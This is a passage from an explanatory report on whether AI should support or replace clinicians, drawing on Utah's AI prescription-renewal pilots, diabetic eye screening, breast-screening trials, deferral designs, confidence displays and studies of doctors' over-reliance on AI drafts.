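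Many patients prefer care led by a clinician. In a Pew Research Center survey published in February 2023, 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. People may choose differently when they would have to wait weeks for a clinician. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle calls repeat use of the renewal service "off the charts". But those patients had already chosen a chatbot once, so their repeat use is weak evidence of what everyone else prefers. These differing preferences are a reason to let each patient ask for a person, as Utah requires, provided that the person is available soon enough to be a practical option.

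### The case for replacement

The "fundamental theorem" of medical informatics is that a person with a computer does better than either alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* points out that results on complex reasoning tasks now contradict it. If the AI alone errs less often than the pair, human review harms patients.

The evidence for this comes from written cases, and many of the doctors in those studies had never used an advanced generative model. Practice should make them better reviewers, but the break-even ratio rises each time the AI improves. Neither side can settle the question in general, but a hospital can decide by running the comparison on its own cases.

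Review also takes time and money. The Utah memorandum contrasts waits of weeks or months for a new-patient appointment with a renewal in minutes, and cites an estimate that links 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking medicines as prescribed. The estimate is weaker evidence than it seems because it covers every reason for missing a medicine. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and includes being unable to afford the drug in that share. After about three months of the pilot, the state did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

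Cost is a harder problem to solve than delay. If a doctor's time costs $120 an hour, Doctronic's $4 fee covers two minutes of it and leaves nothing for the software. Reviewing prescriptions after they go out would remove the delay but not the expense. At that price, careful review of every case can only be a temporary, subsidised arrangement.

A third argument is that where professionals are scarce, the alternative to AI may be no care. Price wants regulators to test medical AI for such places as an independent tool, with experts auditing random samples afterwards, because a tool that needs an expert beside it is useless where there are no experts. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

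Whether the alternative is no care depends on the service. Everyone who asks Doctronic for a renewal has an existing prescription, so a clinician has seen them at some point. According to the company's proposal, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), it also offers video visits with a doctor for $39 and has more than 100 doctors in Utah. Many of its users are therefore choosing between a $4 chatbot and a $39 doctor. For some, a $39 fee may still mean going without the medicine, and the argument fully applies to them. A fair comparison is between the AI and whatever the patient would otherwise have got, which a hospital has to find out rather than assume.

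The last argument is that a reviewer who never disagrees with the AI adds nothing, and it's true that such a reviewer leaves the error rate unchanged. But a reviewer who rarely disagrees may be reviewing a good system. If an AI errs in 1% of cases, even a flawless reviewer has a 37% chance of finding nothing to object to in 100 cases. A manager can check whether a reviewer is missing errors by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. Reviewers who add little accuracy can still produce the record of agreement that a regulator wants to see, but so can reviewing a random sample of cases, or every case for a few months.

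### A procedure for choosing

The premises hold for some decisions and not others, so each decision needs its own choice between support and replacement. Five questions cover most of what matters.

| Question | Favours support | Favours replacement |
|---|---|---|
| How bad is the worst likely error? | Death or lasting harm, with little evidence so far | A repeated test or a wasted visit |
| Can someone undo it? | Not once the action starts | Yes, before it does harm |
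| How much time is there? | Enough for a proper review | Less than a review takes |
| Who errs less on the hospital's own cases? | The pair, or nobody knows | The AI alone, by more than chance |
| Would anyone notice an error? | Late or never | Soon, through a later check |

The fourth question matters most. If nobody knows the answer, the hospital should start with support and measure the results, unless the patients would otherwise get no care. If the expert and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and reviewers will have time to review properly, support is the right choice whatever the other answers are.

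The other questions matter most when the AI alone does better. Serious consequences are then a reason to demand more evidence before letting the AI decide alone. They don't justify bringing the professional back, because a reviewer who adds errors will add serious ones. If errors come to light quickly and staff can correct them, the hospital can gather this evidence by letting the AI decide a small share of cases. If errors stay hidden or do permanent damage, it has to gather the evidence while professionals review every case, and should first create a way of finding errors, such as an independent test on a random sample of patients.

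The choice between support and replacement depends partly on how much time is available. If a decision must take effect within seconds, there is no time to review it, so either the AI or the professional has to decide alone. If the decision can wait for days, the delay for review does the patient little harm.

Utah's officials use a shorter version to decide what to test. They are less willing to allow a pilot the more harm a wrong answer would do and the harder that harm would be to undo. This is sensible for a first experiment, but it leaves out the error rate of the doctors the AI would replace.

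The FDA has a related method, which it published in draft in January 2025 as *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It concerns AI used to produce evidence about medicines, but it transfers well to clinical decisions. *Model influence* is how much the AI's output contributes to a decision compared with other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be. Together they give the *model risk*, which determines how much proof of the model's reliability the FDA expects. With two levels on each scale, the matrix looks like this:

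| | A wrong decision does little harm | A wrong decision does serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's output is one piece of evidence among several | Low risk | Medium risk |
| The AI's output settles the decision | Medium risk | High risk |

In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose and which must stay for monitoring. The model risk is high because the AI has a high influence on the decision and a wrong decision could have severe consequences. If a doctor also assessed each participant independently, the AI's influence would fall, which would lower the risk.

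Moving from support to replacement therefore raises the model risk even if the software stays the same, and so does letting review become a formality. The pharmacist's review appears to put the AI in the top row of the matrix, but with only 72 seconds per prescription, the AI is really in the bottom row for most prescriptions. The matrix doesn't help choose between an AI and a professional because it doesn't include how well the professional performs.

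### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and regular screening finds the damage while treatment can still save the patient's sight. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), the first AI system it allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software's result is either a referral to an eye specialist or a recommendation to screen again in 12 months.

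The authorisation followed a trial that Abràmoff and colleagues reported in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. Staff at 10 US primary care sites, who had no experience of photographing eyes, screened 900 adults with diabetes. Measured against expert graders' readings of better images, the software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. It gave a result for 96% of patients.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The software would find 87 and miss 13, and would also refer about 84 healthy patients. The specialist would then see about 171 people instead of 1,000 and correct the false referrals, though the healthy patients would have made an unnecessary visit. Nobody would correct the 13 misses at the time, but the disease usually progresses slowly and most of those patients will have another test in a year. Because that assumption doesn't hold for everyone, the FDA's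 authorisation excluded pregnant patients, in whom the disease can progress quickly, and people who already had symptoms such as persistent vision loss.

On the five questions, a false alarm does little harm and is easily noticed, while a missed case is serious but can usually be caught later. The AI test's measured advantage is less in its accuracy than in the number of people screened. Wolf and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, published in *Nature Communications* in 2024, of 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes, who were younger than the patients the test is authorised for. Everyone offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed it, whereas only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination within six months. With that difference in uptake, the AI test finds far more disease even though it misses 13% of cases.

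Results depend on the clinic as well as the software. Beede and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system for the same disease in Thai clinics, where it rejected 21% of nurses' images as too poor to grade. Rejecting these images was safer than grading them, but the patients then needed a referral, and some had to travel to another hospital. Even a perfectly accurate screening tool cannot help patients who need a specialist but cannot get to one.

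### Prescription renewals in Utah

Renewing a prescription relies on worse information than reading a retina, though it looks like an easier decision. A Doctronic user proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or label. The software checks the details against Surescripts, a national network that holds dispensing records, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. The chatbot then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the patient has had the right laboratory tests. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to one of the company's doctors.

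The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the programme only after it had started, and in April called for its immediate suspension. It argued that each refill needs a fresh clinical assessment, because patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That defends phase one, but the objection applies most strongly to phase three. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, made this point in May, warning that review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

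Fierce Healthcare reported results for the first five months, which came from the company's own doctors and a small sample. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28%. These are probably shares of the requests that reached a decision, since the AI had completed only about a quarter of all requests by September. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and either the first physician or a second agreed with 97%. The physicians thought 31% of the escalations were overly cautious. So in every 100 cases, the AI would have renewed about two that neither physician approved and sent about nine to a doctor unnecessarily.

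*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the licensing board, also reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is encouraging, but agreement is a weak test because the physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, the AI and both physicians would approve the renewal. A better test would compare a random sample of renewals with the patients' full health records. The state has begun an independent evaluation. Since May, it has also wanted Doctronic to encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth visit, though patients can decline both.

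Utah has also changed the rule for leaving phase one, which explains why published accounts of it differ. The threshold of 250 renewals once covered the whole programme but now applies to each group of medicines separately, and the state must still approve the move. Even 250 renewals are too few to detect rare, serious errors reliably. If reviewers find none in 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or one in 83. An error that happens once in 500 renewals would be missed in about 60% of such tests. Accounts of phase two also conflict. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases at that stage.

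The answers to the five questions differ between drugs on the same list. The May memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and the state has since removed it. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, it proposed that the chatbot ask about signs of bleeding before every refill and pass any positive answer to a doctor, with a compulsory visit at about 90 days. For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts, it proposed requiring a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill. These conditions reveal errors that the chatbot could not discover by asking questions. With them, replacement could be reasonable for the safest groups once the comparison with full records is available. Until then, there is not enough evidence for the programme to leave phase one, although no one had reported a serious safety incident in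 its first three months.

Utah has since moved on to a harder decision, the first prescription, which requires a diagnosis where a renewal does not. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that an app from Nolla Health began issuing first prescriptions for acne in September. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews them daily after they are issued for the next 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The state's FAQ describes stricter rules for such pilots, with two physicians approving every prescription at first, so the published terms are again inconsistent. The app can only choose among approved creams and gels for adults, and it excludes severe acne and pregnant patients. A wrong cream usually causes irritation that the patient can see and stop, so this is arguably a better candidate for replacement than renewing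 a blood thinner.

### Suspected sepsis in a child

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body injures its own organs. Sokol and colleagues cite an estimate that it kills over ten million people a year. The decision to start antibiotics is urgent, but a doctor usually has time to look at the child first. A missed case can be fatal, while needless treatment does less harm, and that harm is hard to trace to any one decision.

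It can be hard to measure whether a model judges better than the experts it would replace. For example, doctors diagnose sepsis in children partly by whether they suspect an infection, and researchers often treat a doctor's order for a laboratory test as a sign of that suspicion. A model trained on such records learns in part to predict what doctors order, so scoring it against the same records cannot show that it judges better than they do. Later results may not show whether the doctor or the model was right either, because some patients are treated for sepsis although no test ever finds the infection.

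This decision should stay with a doctor for now, with AI in support, but a hospital can still divide it. The software could order a blood test by itself when a child's condition worsens, since an unnecessary test does little harm, while the doctor decides on antibiotics. The AI should not be able to override a doctor's concern, because the harm from a false reassurance could not be undone.

### What the law requires

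The law rarely settles this choice firmly. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

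Neither article requires a person to approve each output. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, so a human on the loop could be enough for some uses. EU data protection law also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

The EU AI Act covers most AI that is part of a medical device, and systems for emergency triage. As adopted in 2024, its high-risk rules were to apply to triage systems from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Hospitals can find the dates now in force in the Act's consolidated text.

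In the United States, federal regulation depends mainly on whether software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four conditions: it does not analyse medical images or signals, it works with medical information, it makes recommendations to a health professional, and it lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional need not rely primarily on the software. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions to be more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate.

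These conditions determine which products the FDA regulates, and they do not forbid replacement. The eye-screening system analyses images, so it is a device, and the FDA authorised it to work without a clinician's interpretation. But the exemption gives companies an incentive to leave the final judgement to a clinician, whether or not the clinician has time to make one, because they can then avoid device regulation. Price criticises the FDA's approach for this reliance on clinicians.

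Several US states reserve particular decisions for professionals. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified professional to make any health insurer's decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred AI from making independent therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy and required a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan it generates. A Texas law in force since September 2025 lets practitioners use AI in diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients that they use it.

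Utah took the opposite course and waived its own rules, but it cannot waive federal ones. State and federal law technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), though the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is unclear whether the acne app is a medical device, whether it needed FDA review before launch, and whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed human prescribe. Until a regulator or court settles these questions, a hospital elsewhere that copied Utah's third phase would take a legal risk as well as a clinical one.

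## Designing the work so that AI and professional each add something

A hospital that wants both a professional and an AI involved in a decision must settle who judges first, how much each sees of the other's answer, and which cases need both. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors gained little or nothing from GPT-4. A follow-up about a year later used the same written cases and scoring but a more structured way of working, and doctors did clearly better with AI than without it.

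### Which opinion comes first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) report on this follow-up with 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. They gave GPT-4 a long instruction on how to work with a clinician, but did not retrain it. Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases.

In the AI-first group, the doctor pasted the case into the system, read its list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and then wrote an answer. In the AI-second group, the doctor first wrote a full answer using conventional resources such as Google or a medical reference site, then pasted it in with the case, and could revise it after reading the AI's response. In both groups, the system could also show the doctor's and the AI's answers side by side, mark where they differed, and comment on each diagnosis.

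| | Doctors | Answers scored | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 43 | 146 | 75% |
| AI second (the same 43 doctors, after revising) | 43 | 146 | 82% |
| AI first | 27 | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | none | 30 | 87% |

The paper gives two scores for the AI alone: 90%, which is a median (89.5%, rounded up), and 87%, which appears to be the mean. The doctors' scores are means, so 87% is the fair comparison. Doctors with AI came close to that score without beating it, which is augmentation but not synergy. With only 30 AI answers, the trial could not have detected a small difference in either direction.

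Everett and colleagues credit the new design for the improvement over the earlier trial. Some of it may come from the doctors' greater experience with AI, since only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

The 3-point gap between AI first and AI second could be due to chance. AI first scored 8.9% higher (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 16%) on the "actionable" part of the answer, which covers the final diagnosis and next steps. That was one of several secondary comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. AI first may also be slightly quicker.

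The main drawback of showing the AI's answer first is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A doctor who starts from the AI's list may never think of a diagnosis that isn't on it. The hospital also has no record of what the doctor would have decided alone, so it can't tell when a doctor has abandoned a right answer because of the AI.

Showing the AI's response second does leave that record. After seeing it, doctors improved their actionable decisions in 52 cases and worsened them in 12, or 8%. On the four-point scale for these decisions, they gained 102 points in total and lost 13. The benefit outweighs the harm, and a hospital could review the 12 worse cases to find out what misled the doctors. This approach takes more time, since the professional does the whole job before the AI contributes. People may also defend an answer once they have written it down,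 as the doctors in Chanda's dermatology study did in most of their wrongful overrides.

Another weakness of the AI-second design was that the AI's answer depended on the doctor's. Everett and colleagues noticed this in the transcripts and checked a sample of 58 cases. In 48% of the AI-second cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses. In the AI-first cases, where the AI had not seen a doctor's answer, its analysis contained all three of a comparable doctor's diagnoses in only 3%. Instructing the model to analyse the case before considering the doctor's view was evidently not enough to make its analysis independent.

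The sample was small and covered only two of the six cases, but the difference is too large to ignore. A doctor who finds their own diagnosis on the AI's list will probably feel more certain of it, even if the AI listed it only because the doctor had typed it in. A simple remedy is for the software to send the model the case alone, store its answer, and only then send it what the doctor wrote.

### Comparing independent judgements

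In a stricter design, the professional and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer, and any disagreement goes to another reviewer. Breast screening in Europe already works like this with two radiologists, who read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) separately. Doubtful cases go to a consensus meeting.

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, AI replaced one of the two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that the AI and one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%). AI alone found 2% fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. The study also tried AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists did not see the AI's results, and that any mammogram with an AI risk score above a set threshold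 went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

The value of this design depends on the professional and the AI making different mistakes. Suppose each gets 500 of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong in about 25 cases and disagree in another 950, where a third judge could correct the error. If half of their errors fall on the same cases, they will both be wrong in 250 and disagree in only 500. The hospital might take the drop in disagreements as a good sign, although ten times as many errors would go unnoticed.

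People seem to be poor at allowing for the overlap between an AI's evidence and their own. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own reading, though both came from the same image, so they partly counted the same evidence twice. They also gave the AI too little weight overall. Its predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing them did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did.

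*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that having the AI assist the person is never the best design when both have largely the same information, and that as the AI improves, the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone. A hospital that wants the professional to be a useful second judge should therefore give them information the AI lacks, such as what they can learn by examining or talking with the patient.

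Having the AI and a professional judge each case independently saves work only if the AI replaces a second person who would otherwise have read the case. Most hospital decisions are made by one person, so this design adds work to them.

### Alerts only for likely errors

The AI can also check every case in the background and interrupt only if the professional seems to have made a mistake. The best evidence on this comes from *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 461,818 women and 119 radiologists in German breast screening.

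The radiologist read the mammogram without help. If they judged it normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to reconsider. Radiologists using the software screened 260,739 women and saw 2,233 alerts, fewer than one for every 100 women. They changed their minds 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or one for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues believe the radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers. That may slightly overstate the AI's contribution, because each woman's images had a second reader who might have caught some of them.

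Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and did not recall women for further tests more often when they used it. However, the study was not randomised. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some used it for the easy cases and switched to another program for the rest, so the researchers had to change their analysis to correct for this. Some authors worked for Vara, the company that makes the software.

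More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that would not always have caused harm. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected were correct.

This design avoids anchoring because the professional commits to an answer before seeing anything from the AI. It also rarely interrupts people, so each alert can get proper attention. In the German study, the median reading time was 99 seconds for cases with an alert and 30 seconds for cases the AI had not classified either way.

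But a professional who knows that the AI checks everything may come to treat the lack of an alert as approval. The German software explicitly labelled about 59% of mammograms "normal" in the worklist, and radiologists read those faster, though they still found 20 cancers among them.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial, which combined several of these designs, is the strongest test so far of AI in a real screening programme. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

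The AI, a 2021 version of Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7% of the total. Radiologists could see the score from the start (an AI-first design), but the AI's marks on suspicious areas stayed hidden until the radiologists had finished their own reading and turned the marks on (an AI-second design).

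Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score first to create a "beneficial bias", in which they would search harder where cancer was common and dismiss doubtful findings more readily where it was rare. But if the AI gives a low score to a woman with cancer, her only reader may miss it because the score suggested there was little to find.

| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
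|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Mammogram readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group, with 44% fewer readings. They also used their own judgement. Their instructions were to recall every woman in the highest-risk 1% or so unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9%.

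Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial met its aim of showing that AI support was no more than 20% worse, but it did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

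Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation, because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers in the following two years (the rates imply about 82 with AI and 93 without). Most of the additional cancers must therefore be ones that would otherwise have been found later still, or never. Earlier treatment may well help many of these women, but the trial has not yet shown how many.

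MASAI does not show which part of the design produced its results, because every woman in the AI group got the risk score, the changed number of readers and, for higher scores, the marks. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone. It does show that AI can take over a large part of the reading without a detectable rise in missed cancers, while a radiologist still looks at every image.

### Deferral

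An invented example of 10,000 cases shows that deferral can produce fewer errors than either the AI or the professionals would make alone, even if the AI is the worse judge overall.

| | AI's errors | Professionals' errors |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 easier cases | 30 (0.5%) | 120 (2%) |
| 4,000 harder cases | 360 (9%) | 160 (4%) |
| All 10,000 cases | 390 | 280 |

If the AI decides the easier cases and professionals decide the harder ones, they make 190 errors in total, 30 by the AI and 160 by the professionals. That is 90 fewer than professionals make alone and 200 fewer than the AI makes alone. Professionals make more errors than the AI on the easier cases, perhaps because they are bored or rushed.

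The rule for telling the two groups apart does not have to be perfect. If it mistakenly sends 400 of the harder cases to the AI and 400 of the easier ones to professionals, the total rises to 216, still well below 280.

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, add the cost of the professional's time. Let L(AI) be the expected harm if the AI's answer stands, L(joint) the expected harm if a professional is consulted, and c the cost of consulting them. The AI should pass on the case if:

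L(AI) > L(joint) + c

In the example, professionals read the 4,000 harder cases and prevent 200 errors, or one for every 20 cases they read. That may be worthwhile on a normal day but not on a night when one doctor is covering three wards. Gao and colleagues therefore designed a method that adjusts to changes in the burden of human review without retraining the model. In their tests, which included records of radiologists working with AI, it performed as well as or better than the methods they compared it with.

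The German screening study gives a realistic estimate of how much work AI could save radiologists. Eisemann and colleagues calculated from past data what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms that the AI labelled normal. Radiologists would have had 57% fewer mammograms to read. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and 15% fewer women would have been recalled. The 20 cancers that radiologists found among the "normal" mammograms would have been missed, but the AI's alerts led radiologists to find 204 others.

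The example assumes that professionals will keep making errors in 4% of the harder cases, but that rate may rise. Deferral cuts their caseload from 10,000 mostly routine cases to 4,000 hard ones. They lose the practice that routine cases gave them, including a sense of what a normal case looks like, and they have no easy stretches in the day. If their error rate on the harder cases rises to 6.25%, they make 250 errors instead of 160, and the whole benefit of deferral is gone. Deferral may also save less time than expected. If an easier case takes two minutes and a harder one takes six, it removes 60% of the cases but only a third of the working time.

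Pilots face a similar problem with autopilots, and Ong and colleagues suggest that clinicians, like pilots, should do at least a set amount of work unaided. In the example, giving professionals a random tenth of the easier cases would add about 9 errors, for a total of 199. The increase is small, and in return professionals would keep up their practice and the hospital could continually compare the AI with its staff on routine work.

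Deferral also becomes less useful as the AI improves. Once the AI makes fewer than 160 errors on the harder cases, passing them on does harm. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied this with an online experiment in which people judged whether statements were true. With GPT-4o, the best arrangement was for the AI to decide when it was confident and leave the other statements to people, which was more accurate than full automation. In a later version of the paper, they estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol instead, the best arrangement would pass far fewer statements to people and be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. Checking facts online differs from medicine, where professionals can also examine the patient, but a hospital should expect to revise which cases the AI passes on each time it changes models.

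### Separate roles for AI and radiologist

Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue that dividing up the work should be the normal arrangement in radiology. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises their editorial. They believe that radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, so that showing them its opinion adds uncertainty. They propose three ways of separating the roles:

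- The AI goes first with a different task, such as gathering the relevant history from the patient's record, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist interprets the scan first, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The AI handles some cases entirely, radiologists handle others, and the two share the remainder.

In the first two, the AI and the doctor never give an opinion on the same question, unlike in the AI-first and AI-second designs in Everett's trial. The editorial, quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, describes dividing the workflow into "segments best suited to each party's unique capabilities". A hospital could also vary the arrangement, for instance by having AI read chest X-rays first overnight and doctors go first when teaching trainees.

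The best support for this comes from an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, including Rajpurkar. They used their data to work out who should diagnose each case and found that most should go to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. But the AI dates from about 2019, and they measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced radiologists, since most chest conditions have no definitive test.

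The breast-screening studies are evidence against always separating the roles of AI and professional. In both Germany and Sweden, radiologists looked at the same images as the AI, saw some of its output and found more cancers. Both programmes carefully controlled when that output appeared. Agarwal and colleagues also calculate that far more cases would suit a radiologist with AI if radiologists correctly combined the AI's output with their own reading. The case for separate roles is therefore strongest where a hospital displays the AI's opinion without having designed and tested a way of using it. Separation also has the same drawback as deferral if the AI takes the routine cases.

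### What displayed confidence does

Many tools show the AI's confidence as a percentage or a colour. This display is useful only if the confidence is *calibrated*, meaning answers shown with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. If a tool shows 95% confidence on each of 1,000 answers but only 85% are right, a professional who trusts the display expects 50 errors when there are 150.

A tool calibrated in one clinic can give wrong probabilities in another. In the invented thyroid example, a displayed cancer risk of 33% for a flagged nodule would be accurate in the first clinic but about eight times too high in the clinic where cancer was rarer.

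An AI's predictions can do harm even when they accurately convey its uncertainty. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI's predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was highly confident and worsened them when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were confident. A prediction near the middle of the scale contains little information, but it can still lead a radiologist to abandon a correct reading.

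This matters most for deferral, because the professional receives the cases on which the AI is unsure. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bondi and colleagues in which people did better when they were told that the AI had deferred a case but were not shown its prediction. In the fact-checking experiment, showing the prediction on such cases made almost no difference. On this evidence, withholding the prediction is the safer default, and a hospital can test showing it.

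Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction, although in their experiment the benefit of the information outweighed the lost effort. They also found that a simple three-level display, such as red, yellow and green, worked about as well as exact probabilities when people had to make every decision themselves. A hospital may therefore lose little by choosing the simpler display.

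People respond to the number on the screen, so a designer could exaggerate it to make sceptical doctors follow good advice more often. But this would also mislead doctors who already trust the tool, and anyone who found out would have reason to doubt every later number.

### When explanations help

The explanation meant to help a professional judge an AI's answer may have little to do with how the AI reached it. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022), in *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, warn that software often generates explanations after the fact for models that nobody can follow. These explanations don't necessarily give the real reasons for the output, and they can make doctors wrongly believe they understand it. For example, the pneumonia algorithm that had learned features of its own hospital could have come with a plausible explanation for every X-ray.

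Language models make this harder to notice because they write fluent reasons for wrong answers as easily as for right ones. Ong and colleagues add that very detailed or poorly calibrated explanations can make decisions worse by encouraging unwarranted trust in the tool. They suggest judging an explanation more by whether it helps the clinician use the tool safely than by its depth or technical accuracy.

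A practical test of an AI's explanation is whether the professional can check it against something other than the AI. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, but can't check a general statement that the pattern is typical of cancer in the same way. In Everett's trial, the AI told one doctor that a patient had a fever, and the doctor objected that the case did not say so. The recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. The doctor could catch the mistake because the AI's reasoning was specific.

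## Over-reliance on AI advice and what reduces it

Unlike the doctor in Everett's trial who objected to the fever, many reviewers don't read the AI's output closely. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients, four of which contained a serious error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 13 of the 20 missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. One draft offered general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and five doctors noticed the error. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the flawed drafts unedited, and 90% said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance.

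The catch rate was therefore at most 35% for each error, close to the 34% in Chanda's dermatology study. The doctors might have missed some of these errors anyway, since the simulation did not compare them with doctors writing replies from scratch. But most of the drafts were sound, and Biro and colleagues suspect that this made the doctors less vigilant.

### Wrong flags and missing flags

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines two kinds of mistake that over-reliance can produce. In a *commission error*, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when an endocrinologist orders a biopsy of an obvious cyst because the tool flagged it. In an *omission error*, a clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt, as when an endocrinologist overlooks a cancer because the tool did not flag it.

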